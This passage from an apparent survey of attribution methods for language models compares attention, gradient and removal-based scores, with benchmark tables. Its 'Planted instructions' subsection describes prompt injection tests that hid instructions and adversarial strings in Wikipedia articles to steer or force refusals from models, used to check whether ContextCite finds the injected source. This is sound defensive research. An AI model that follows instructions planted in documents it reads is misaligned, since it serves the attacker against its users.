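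### AT2: learning which heads to read

If some heads fetch the facts in an answer and others track punctuation, a weighted average should work better than a plain one. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed this idea into a method called AT2. It gives every head a coefficient θ, and the score of source s is

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Attnₗₕ(s),

where Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients.

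In a model with two heads, head 1 might give the date sentence a weight of 0.1 and the colour sentence 0.8 while the model writes the answer, and head 2 might give them 0.6 and 0.1. Plain averaging ranks the colour sentence first, with a score of 0.45 against 0.35 for the date sentence. With coefficients of 0.1 for head 1 and 0.9 for head 2, the date sentence ranks first, with 0.55 against 0.17.

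AT2 learns the coefficients from removals:

1. It takes 2,000 training examples, each with a context and an answer that the model has written.
2. For each example it draws 32 random sets of tokens, with every token having an even chance of removal, and hides them from all the heads with an attention mask.
3. It runs the model on each altered example, which takes 64,000 forward passes in total, and converts the probability of a sentence in the answer into log-odds.
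4. It adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as strongly as possible with those log-odds.

The coefficients then stay fixed. To explain a new answer, AT2 combines the attention weights for that answer and removes nothing.

An example with Phi-3.5-mini shows how much attention heads differ. The context describes an American football game, and the model writes that the kicker Neil Rackers made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gives high weights to exactly those three numbers, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to unrelated parts of the context. Averaged attention gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word. AT2 and a ContextCite-style fit with 256 removals pick out words related to the field goals.

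Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples from each of four datasets, which covered news summaries and three kinds of question answering. They measured LDS and the top-5 drop with both tokens and sentences as sources. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and the gradient norm. It performed about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each example using many removals, even on Phi, where averaged attention again did badly.

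AT2 also performed about as well when its coefficients were trained on a general collection of instructions as when they were trained on the task in question. This suggests that a head's usefulness is fairly stable across texts, at least for summaries and questions about documents. Although AT2 was trained on the removal of single tokens, it also worked for sentences.

The learned coefficients may explain the difference between Llama and Phi. The largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B, so a plain average over all layers would dilute the useful signal more in Phi. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry do not test this explanation.

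They also applied AT2 to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out intermediate thoughts before its final response. The sources were parts of the thoughts and, if the example had one, the context. The questions came from DROP, which requires reasoning about a paragraph, and from a set of opinion surveys on global issues. AT2 again beat averaged attention and the gradient norm and came close to the fits for single examples. The model could write at most 4,096 tokens, and the test left out examples in which it hadn't finished its thoughts by then, so the longest chains of reasoning are missing.

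Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of one backward pass on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, even when it had to recompute the attention weights because fast attention code had not stored them. The gradient norm therefore took more computation than AT2 in this test and gave worse results. Fitting to a single example takes at least 32 forward passes to reach similar quality. At that rate, training AT2, which takes 64,000 passes, would save computation only after about 2,000 explained answers, and each new model needs its own training.

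AT2 is the best evidence so far that attention weights can substitute for removal, although removals are still needed to learn which heads to trust. Training starts from equal coefficients, which reproduce averaged attention exactly, so the whole improvement over averaging comes from fitting the coefficients to the effects of removal.

AT2 has limits that more training examples would not remove. It adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent a case where either of two sentences alone would be enough for the answer. Attention weights also do not depend on the target, so if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, AT2 cannot separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog". ContextCite's check on held-out removals can also test AT2's scores for a particular text.

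### Gradient scores compared with one another

Liu and colleagues tested gradients more thoroughly, comparing three scores of their own with Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and random scores. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from talks, each with an English translation, and the target is the last word of the translation. They removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros.

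The table gives the AOPC for each combination, and a more negative value is better. Liu and colleagues call the "Gradient norm" score Semantic Scope.

| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated Gradients | Input×Gradient | Gradient norm | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, IWSLT | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
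| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, IWSLT | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IWSLT | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
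| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, IWSLT | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

Every gradient score beat random scores by a wide margin, so the gradient at the real input helps predict the effect of removing a token. The gradient scores mostly differ much less from one another. On LLaMA-3.2 1B with LAMBADA, Fisher Scope beat Input×Gradient by only 0.036, while both beat random scores by more than 1.

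For each row, Liu and colleagues compared the best of their three scores with the better of the two older methods, passage by passage. Their best score did significantly better in 10 of the 12 rows. The result for Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation was inconclusive. The comparison somewhat favours the new scores, because Liu and colleagues chose from three new scores but only two older methods, and made both choices using the same passages as the test.

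Integrated Gradients had a clear lead of 0.145 for Gemma-3 4B on translation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's design may be responsible. Most of its layers attend only to nearby text and a few attend to all the text, which could affect gradients differently at different distances. They leave the question open, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma did not show the same pattern.

The choice of replacement is another possible reason. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a padding token's embedding in place of zeros, and Integrated Gradients no longer won, scoring −0.42 for Gemma-3 4B on translation against −0.48 for Temperature Scope. For Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA, Input×Gradient was far ahead of Integrated Gradients with zeros (−1.56 against −0.69), but the two were nearly equal with padding tokens (−0.80 and −0.81). One of the new scores was best or tied for best in all 12 rows of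 the repeated test.

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope do not depend on which token is correct, yet they often predicted the fall in that token's probability better than scores designed for it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that affect the whole distribution are usually the ones the likely predictions depend on. This may be less true of narrow contrasts, such as "1932" versus "1933", which Temperature Scope can miss.

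This comparison did not include attention, leave-one-out or a linear fit to removals. Its table therefore ranks gradient scores without showing how close any of them comes to methods that actually remove text. The gradient norm did worse than such methods in the ContextCite and AT2 tests.

### Reasoning traces and newer models

Each step in a reasoning model's output may depend on the prompt and on earlier steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, which removes one sentence or step at a time and fits a linear formula to the results. A single run without step 3 shows how the log-probability of every later step changes. A prompt of 5 sentences followed by 40 steps would therefore need about 45 extra runs in total to score all the links between them, rather than 45 for each step.

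Wei and colleagues also tried to avoid most of these runs. Their method sets the attention to a step to zero in one layer and passes the altered result almost directly to the output, skipping the remaining layers. The table compares it with removal on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The score is the area under a curve showing how far the log-probability falls as one removes up to 20% of the earlier steps, starting with the highest-ranked. A larger area is better. "DS" marks models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. Thought Anchors is an earlier method that masks one sentence at a time and measures the resulting KL divergence.

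| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| The model's own ranking | 107.3 | 117.8 | 61.4 | 67.5 |
| Cheap attention method | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The figures for the last three methods are for the best version of each. The low-compute attention method reached only 35 to 51% of AttriCoT's area and did about as well as prompting the model to rank its own steps. This is weak evidence against attention in general, because the method changes a single layer and, unlike AT2, does not learn which heads matter. AttriCoT also has an advantage because it measures the same fall in log-probability as the test. Also removing pairs of steps doubled AttriCoT's number of runs but raised its area by less than 1%.

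If removal comes to need less compute, there is less reason to use attention or gradients in its place. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model runs are enough to approximate all leave-one-out scores at once with a mathematical guarantee, provided that the model's responses meet a stability condition.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and again with all the sources removed and replaced by an end-of-sequence token, then measures how far the log-probability of the whole response falls. It divides this fall among the tokens in a single backward pass, using the average slope between the two runs at each step instead of the slope at the original input. This avoids the overestimate that the plain gradient gave for x².

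A comparison of seven methods on Qwen3-8B used 1,243 examples. The test replaces the highest-ranked tokens with end-of-sequence tokens in 20 steps and measures the area under the curve of the remaining score, so a smaller area is better. The target was the full response, including the reasoning. Information Flow Routes traces the most influential computations inside the model back to the input, and FlashTrace follows importance backwards through the model's intermediate steps.

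| Method | Find four values of one key | Find eight keys | Follow a variable through six steps | HotpotQA | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Context length probing | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| AttnLRP | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| FlashTrace | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
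| DeltaTrace | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest area on 10 of the 13 tasks, and FlashTrace had the lowest on the other three, which require several keys. On Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes ordinary attention with layers that carry a running memory, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks. DeltaTrace's lead may partly reflect the design of the test, because the test inserts end-of-sequence tokens and DeltaTrace explains the effect of inserting those same tokens.

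More surprisingly, the perturbation baseline and context length probing did worse than methods that trace information through the model, even though the test works by masking text. Scores from one kind of removal can therefore be poor predictors of the effects of others. For instance, context length probing scores a token by what it adds to the text after it, whereas the test masks tokens throughout the prompt. Liang and colleagues did not include a method fitted to the effects of random removals, such as ContextCite, so their results do not contradict the earlier benchmarks.

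Long responses raise another problem because the prompt may influence the answer mainly through the intermediate reasoning. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this with FlashTrace, which finds the reasoning steps that matter for the answer and then traces those steps back to the prompt. They report that tracing back through the reasoning even once makes the scores more faithful, and that FlashTrace is more than 130 times as fast as existing methods on long-context retrieval and multi-step reasoning.

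## Whether removal is a fair test of an explanation

Most of the comparisons so far tested attention, gradients and perturbation by removing text and recording how the output changed. One objection is that a text with gaps is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change because the text is odd and not because the missing words mattered. Another is that the test may be circular, favouring methods that themselves work by removal. Both objections apply to the finding that ContextCite and AT2, which learn from removals, beat plain averages of attention and gradients.

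### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many removal tests use two measures that DeYoung and colleagues defined in 2020. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives them in their simplest form. If p is the probability of the original answer and r is the set of highest-scoring tokens,

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without r),

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(r alone).

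A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the answer is much less probable without r, and a sufficiency near 0, because r alone makes the answer almost as probable as the full text does. In the earlier example with three sentences, the probability of "1932" was 0.9 with the full context, 0.2 without the date sentence and 0.8 with only the date sentence. An explanation that selects the date sentence has a comprehensiveness of 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0.1. The top-k drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale.

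Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree about an explanation when the text repeats a fact. If the text gives the date twice and the explanation selects one mention, both measures can be 0. That is a good score for sufficiency, because the selected mention is enough for the answer, but a bad score for comprehensiveness, because the model can do without it. Testing sufficiency also changes the text more, since keeping only the top 20% of the tokens means deleting the other 80%.

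### Text unlike the training data

Hase, Xie and Bansal raised the problem of unnatural inputs in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) and argued that altered texts should resemble the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a given kind of alteration and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. Ordinary perturbation methods fail the second requirement, even when their scores predict well. The objection that altered inputs are unnatural is weaker when whole sentences are removed than when single tokens are.

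The type of alteration can change which method looks better. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested averaged attention and a gradient score on seven causal models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced it with tokens from other examples. They measured how much of the original prediction survived and compared the result with those for 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beat, so 50% is no better than chance.

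When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The gradient's win rate was nearly the same with deletion (83.7%) and replacement (83.4%), so attention was slightly ahead of the gradient with deletion but far behind it with replacement. On long film reviews, attention in the same model did better with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%).

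Comparison with random selections also revealed failures that raw scores would not show, because deleting most of a text harms the prediction whichever tokens remain. With deletion, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50%, 14 for gradients and 4 for attention, although some were only just below. Basu and Chakraborty found that the gradient often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

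Replacing words doesn't make the text natural either. One example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", and the inserted words can add evidence of their own. So the disagreement is a good reason not to trust a ranking based on close scores from a single kind of removal, but it doesn't show which result is right.

### An editor that keeps the text natural

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, rewrote the important words instead of removing them. The model under study classifies a text by predicting a label, such as "positive", as the next word. The test has four steps:

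1. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour the predicted label over the second most likely one.
2. The program masks the top 10% of the tokens.
3. A second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with words meant to produce the other label.
4. If the prediction does not flip, the program masks another 10% and tries again, up to a limit of 50%.

The editor should need to replace fewer tokens when the attribution is better. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explained the predictions of two versions of Google's Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one trained to follow instructions in general. They trained Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B as editors to fill in masked text so that it matched a given label.

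To check whether the altered texts were natural, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted those to which the classifying model assigned a lower probability than to 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-following Gemma on short film reviews, 1% to 11% of the edited texts failed this check. The failure rate was 20% to 81% for deletion and above 93% for "unknown" or mask tokens. Hiding tokens with an attention mask, as AT2 does in training, gave rates of 63% to 81%. For the fine-tuned Gemma, hardly any texts failed, whatever the alteration. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to fine-tuning, which makes models less sensitive to style, so the low rates do not mean that the texts were natural.

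The table gives the percentage of tokens masked, averaged over the three editors, with 200 texts per dataset. Lower is better, and a text that never flipped counts as 50%. SST-2 contains short film reviews, IMDB contains long ones, and AG News contains news items sorted by topic.

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Fine-tuned, AG News | Instruct, SST-2 | Instruct, IMDB | Instruct, AG News |
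|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Input×Gradient | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Erasure of one token | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

For the fine-tuned model on film reviews, the gradient norm did slightly better than erasure, which directly measures the effect of removing text. So gradients can compete with a removal method when the test does not delete text. Integrated Gradients did no better than random scores on that model, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh averaged only five points along its path, and the method's inventors recommended at least 20.

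The results are less encouraging for the instruction-following model, which is closer to a chatbot. The best method beat random scores by about four points on each set of film reviews, and no method consistently beat random scores on news topics.

The choice of editor had little effect on how the methods ranked. For the instruction-following model, the rankings from the three editors agreed well with one another, while those from deletion, mask tokens and attention masks did not. This supports the claim that unnatural text distorts removal tests, but the editors' rankings could be consistent and still be wrong.

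Editing also differs from removal because an editor can replace a neutral word with "terrible". The test therefore shows where new words can change the label, and the original words there need not be the ones that produced it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor might exploit shortcuts in the classifier. *From Plausible to Actionable* similarly warns that synthetic texts can contain hidden patterns that language models respond to. The experiment covered only classification and did not include attention maps.

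### Removal methods judged by removal

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest form of the circularity objection. A test that deletes a single token and measures the change in the output computes that token's leave-one-out score. It therefore measures agreement between two attribution methods rather than faithfulness.

They demonstrated the problem with a BERT classifier for film reviews and three perturbation methods: leave-one-out; Marg, which averages over plausible replacements for a word; and HEDGE, which replaces the surrounding words with padding tokens. Each method got the best (highest) score when the test altered the text in the way most similar to its own.

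| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Some of this advantage is mathematically guaranteed. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, show that leave-one-out is optimal on two measures: whether removing the top word changes the decision, and how well the scores match the effects of removing each word alone. More generally, we can define a method to maximise any measure of quality, or a measure that ranks any chosen method first.

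They put this into practice by searching directly for the ranking of words with the best difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On a RoBERTa classifier for film reviews, the search scored 0.720, LIME 0.649, Integrated Gradients 0.481, leave-one-out 0.469 and the gradient norm 0.218. The search also did well on other measures and in tests with a known answer, so it had not merely exploited the measure it optimized. Leave-one-out's modest score shows that removing words one at a time does not guarantee an advantage when the test removes many.

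Researchers who build methods on removal can reply that they define influence as the effect of removal. In the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues call an attribution effective insofar as it predicts what happens when sources are included or excluded. The AT2 paper, also by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, holds that removing an influential source should significantly affect the model's behaviour. Under this definition the test measures influence directly, so the circularity of judging removal-based methods by removal is harmless.

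A removal test measures only how the output changes when part of the context is removed. If two sentences give the same date, an attention map can correctly show which one a head attended to and still fail the test, because the model can get the date from the other sentence. A gradient can also predict the effect of removal poorly even if it accurately predicts the effect of small changes to the embeddings.

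The reply also only partly addresses the problem that removing context can leave unnatural text. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt should count any effect of the unnatural text, because the model will be given the shortened version. But that effect is a source of error if they want to know why the model answered as it did from the full prompt.

To match the test to the question, Nguyen proposes altering only the text that may receive credit, holding everything else fixed, and measuring the same score that the attribution explains. If the target is a complete answer, the test should rescore the original answer, because generating a new one would address a different question.

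He also shows what can go wrong with a mismatched standard. On OLMoE-1B-7B, the Integrated Gradients scores did not add up to the total they are supposed to explain, but rejecting them for that reason would have meant rejecting a useful ranking. Their ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the output tokens when he deleted the top-ranked tokens, and for 78% when he restored them to an empty input. The size of the error in the total correlated only weakly with success in these tests (−0.26 and −0.22).

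### Masking words according to their scores

The measures described so far rank tokens by score and ignore how far apart the scores are. Two newer measures, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, use the scores as probabilities. If token i has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps its embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness test keeps the embedding with probability 1 − sᵢ, so it usually masks high-scoring tokens.

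Both measures compare the distribution over next tokens before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance

H(p, p′) = (1/√2) √(Σₖ (√pₖ − √p′ₖ)²),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Let D be the distance after masking and D₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D)/D₀ and Soft-NC = D/D₀.

Higher scores are better for both, unlike the original sufficiency measure. If masking everything changes the prediction by 0.6 and keeping the high-scoring tokens reduces the change to 0.3, Soft-NS is 0.5.

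Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. A method with higher average scores keeps more text in the sufficiency test, which makes the original prediction easier to preserve. On IMDb film reviews with Llama, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 to 80:

| Scores | Expected words kept | Soft-NS |
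|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input×Gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table, probably because they kept about four times as many words as most of those methods did. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.

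Their correction, π-Soft, fixes the expected share of tokens kept in the sufficiency test at a chosen value π. It raises every score to a power α and chooses α separately for each set of scores so that

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.64 and 0.04, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.5. The first would keep 0.68 tokens on average and the second 1.4. For π = 0.5, the first needs α = 0.5, which turns its scores into 0.80 and 0.20. The second needs α of about 2.25, which gives 0.79 and 0.21. Both now keep one token on average, and the two methods turn out to say nearly the same thing. For comprehensiveness, π is the expected share masked. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

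The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the input more natural. "Soft" refers to the random choice of which tokens to mask, and each masked token still becomes a vector of zeros that matches no word.

### What the corrected measures found

No method led overall on sufficiency in Huang and Chan's current results, and most beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. This matters because people usually read an attribution for its few highest scores, which cover only a small part of the text.

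An earlier version of the paper gives average areas for Llama and Mistral over five datasets, three for classification and two for open-ended text. Grad-ELLM led on sufficiency for both models in that version, but the current version no longer claims this.

| Scores (earlier version) | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
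| Attention | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
| Plain gradient | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 |
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |

Random scores beat attention and Value Zeroing in all four columns. They also beat all three gradient methods, except on Mistral's sufficiency, where the plain gradient did slightly better and Input×Gradient tied. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral depends on text more evenly than Llama does, but they did not test this.

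The comprehensiveness averages for Llama are fragile because a few values above 1 dominate them. A value above 1 means that masking part of the text changed the prediction more than masking all of it. Random scores reached 2.381 on yes-or-no questions, and Value Zeroing reached 2.396 on biographies but less than 0.4 on the other four datasets.

The attention scores came from the last layer only, so this is a weak test of attention in general. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, average sufficiency was highest for attention (0.619) and lowest for random scores (0.510).

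### Grad-ELLM: attention and gradients combined

Grad-ELLM multiplies a gradient by a modified attention weight. In each layer, it takes the gradient w of the target's logit with respect to the attention block's output at the last position. The score of position i is

score(i) = max(0, λᵢ w·vᵢ),

where vᵢ is the position's value vector and λᵢ its weight. The method adds these scores over several layers. With ordinary attention weights, this would be value times gradient, with negative results set to zero.

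However, Huang and Chan replace the softmax weights in Grad-ELLM because these often concentrate on a few tokens. They rescale the dot products of the query and keys so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. In the earlier single-head example, the attention weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the values 0, 1 and 5. The softmax weights would give scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, while the rescaled ones give 0, 0.61 and 0. The third token contributed most to the output but scores 0 because it had the smallest dot product. In a long text this happens to few tokens, but Grad-ELLM's weights are still not those the model used.

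Its results are mixed. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it narrowly had the best average comprehensiveness (0.420 to attention's 0.416), but its sufficiency of 0.593 was below attention's. In an ordinary deletion test, it came second on Llama and third on Mistral. When the test instead restored tokens in order of importance, it did worse than attention, Value Zeroing and all the gradient methods. Huang and Chan explain that its scores are spread over many tokens, so small errors easily change their order.

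Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers that did best for each model and dataset on the same measures they report. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods without such tuning. Grad-ELLM's clearest benefit is speed. It explained an IMDb review with Llama-8B in 0.32 seconds, compared with 45.2 seconds for Value Zeroing.

### Whether attention may readjust

When a test masks a token, the model normally computes new attention weights for the altered text, which Huang and Chan call dynamic routing. Under fixed routing, they reuse the attention weights from the original text after masking, so the output changes mainly because the masked tokens no longer supply their content.

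Fixed and dynamic routing differ much as Value Zeroing and leave-one-out do. Fixed routing gives no credit to a token that supplied no content, while dynamic routing also counts the attention the token drew away from others. The difference also matters for words that guide attention. In the bridge question, "open" may help a head attend to "1932" without supplying the date. Masking "open" under fixed routing leaves the head's attention on "1932", so the word can seem unimportant, whereas under dynamic routing the head might no longer attend to the date.

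Fixed routing therefore tests whether a token's content mattered given the original attention weights, while dynamic routing tests what the model would do without that content. Neither test is neutral, and under fixed routing the weights no longer match the queries and keys of the altered text. This problem is similar to the one Wiegreffe and Pinter raised about detached weights in the debate over attention.

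The table shows the averages with fixed routing over the same five datasets, and higher is again better.

| Scores | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.569 | 0.516 | 0.542 | 0.609 |
| Plain gradient | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.553 | 0.644 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.582 | 0.523 | 0.551 | 0.611 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.571 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.601 |
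| Value Zeroing | 0.574 | 0.532 | 0.533 | 0.609 |
| Random | 0.482 | 0.466 | 0.476 | 0.602 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.664 |

With fixed routing, every method beat random scores on sufficiency, but the methods scored close to one another. Value Zeroing had the highest comprehensiveness on Llama, perhaps because, like the test, it removes a token's value while keeping the attention weights. Grad-ELLM's lead on Mistral comes largely from short film reviews, where random scores did almost as well. Huang and Chan conclude that attention falls short as an attribution because some attended words have little effect. Attention does trail the best sufficiency score, which fits their view, but only by 0.013 on Llama and 0.011 on Mistral.

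Gradient methods require a similar choice in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward blocks. Nguyen computed Integrated Gradients on OLMoE twice, first rerunning the router at each point on the path and then keeping the routing fixed to that of the real input. With 200 points, the sum of the scores differed from its expected total by a median of 47% when the router was rerun and 17% when the routing was fixed.

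## Tests in which the source of the answer is known

Researchers can avoid some of the dispute over removal by arranging the source of an answer in advance. They can plant a sentence that changes the output, mix a relevant passage with an irrelevant one, or teach a model certain facts and then show it the same facts in a prompt. They then check whether the attribution method identifies the source. These tests depend on the researchers being right about the source, which is sometimes less certain than it looks.

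### Planted instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document so that a model reading the document will follow it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in Wikipedia articles and used ContextCite, their method based on randomly removing parts of the context, to explain the resulting answers. The planted instruction was the highest-scoring source more than 95% of the time.

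One of the articles was about a Transformers comic series, and the question was "What are transformers?" The planted sentence was an instruction to start the answer with "Attention is all you" and to mention the transformer architecture. If the model does so, the answer almost certainly came from that sentence, because nothing else in the article would lead to it.

Some of the samples were very small. For Phi-3-mini, there were 20 hand-written attacks and 22 that used strings of characters found by an automated search. The search had made 1,000 attempts to make the model refuse to summarise an article, and only these 22 worked. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe one miss in the first set and two in the second, which leaves at most 39 successes out of 42, or 93%. The overall figure of more than 95% presumably also reflects their attacks on Llama-3-8B.

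Two of the misses may not be real errors by ContextCite. In one, the planted sentence was an instruction to talk about 10-ball when describing a Japanese pool player. The model gave a mostly normal answer with a false reference to 10-ball added. ContextCite ranked the planted sentence among the top three sources but not first, which seems reasonable because most of the answer came from the rest of the article. In the other, ContextCite attributed a refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise that article even without the planted string, so ContextCite's attribution was probably correct and the test had mislabelled the source.

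The results are good evidence that ContextCite can find one sentence with a large effect. Leave-one-out should find such a sentence too, since no other sentence in the article can take its place. The test provides much less evidence about answers that combine several facts, or about facts that the context repeats.

### Better answers from a shorter context

Attributions can also be judged by whether they help the model answer better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer a question from the full context, kept only the sources that ContextCite ranked highest, and had the model answer again. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles. The contexts in both datasets contain a lot of irrelevant text, and in both the model gave better answers on average from the shortened contexts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues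 later reported that pruning contexts by scores from AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head, also improved HotpotQA answers across several models.

ContextCite's scores also helped the model check its own answers. The model received either the top-ranked sources or the whole context, and classified whether the answer followed from that text. Its classifications separated correct from incorrect answers substantially better with the top-ranked sources alone.

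These results show that the high-scoring text contained useful information, but not that the scores were faithful, because a good search engine could also pick out relevant passages without examining the model. On HotpotQA, the procedure kept every document containing a top-ranked sentence, so ContextCite only had to choose any sentence from the right document.

A faithful attribution can also be useless for this purpose. If the model answered wrongly because it relied on a sentence with the wrong date, pruning the context to that sentence would lead it to repeat the mistake. Failure would be more informative if the original answer was correct and the model could no longer give it from the top-ranked sources, because the scores must then have missed something it needed.

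### HETA: attention, gradients and masking in one score

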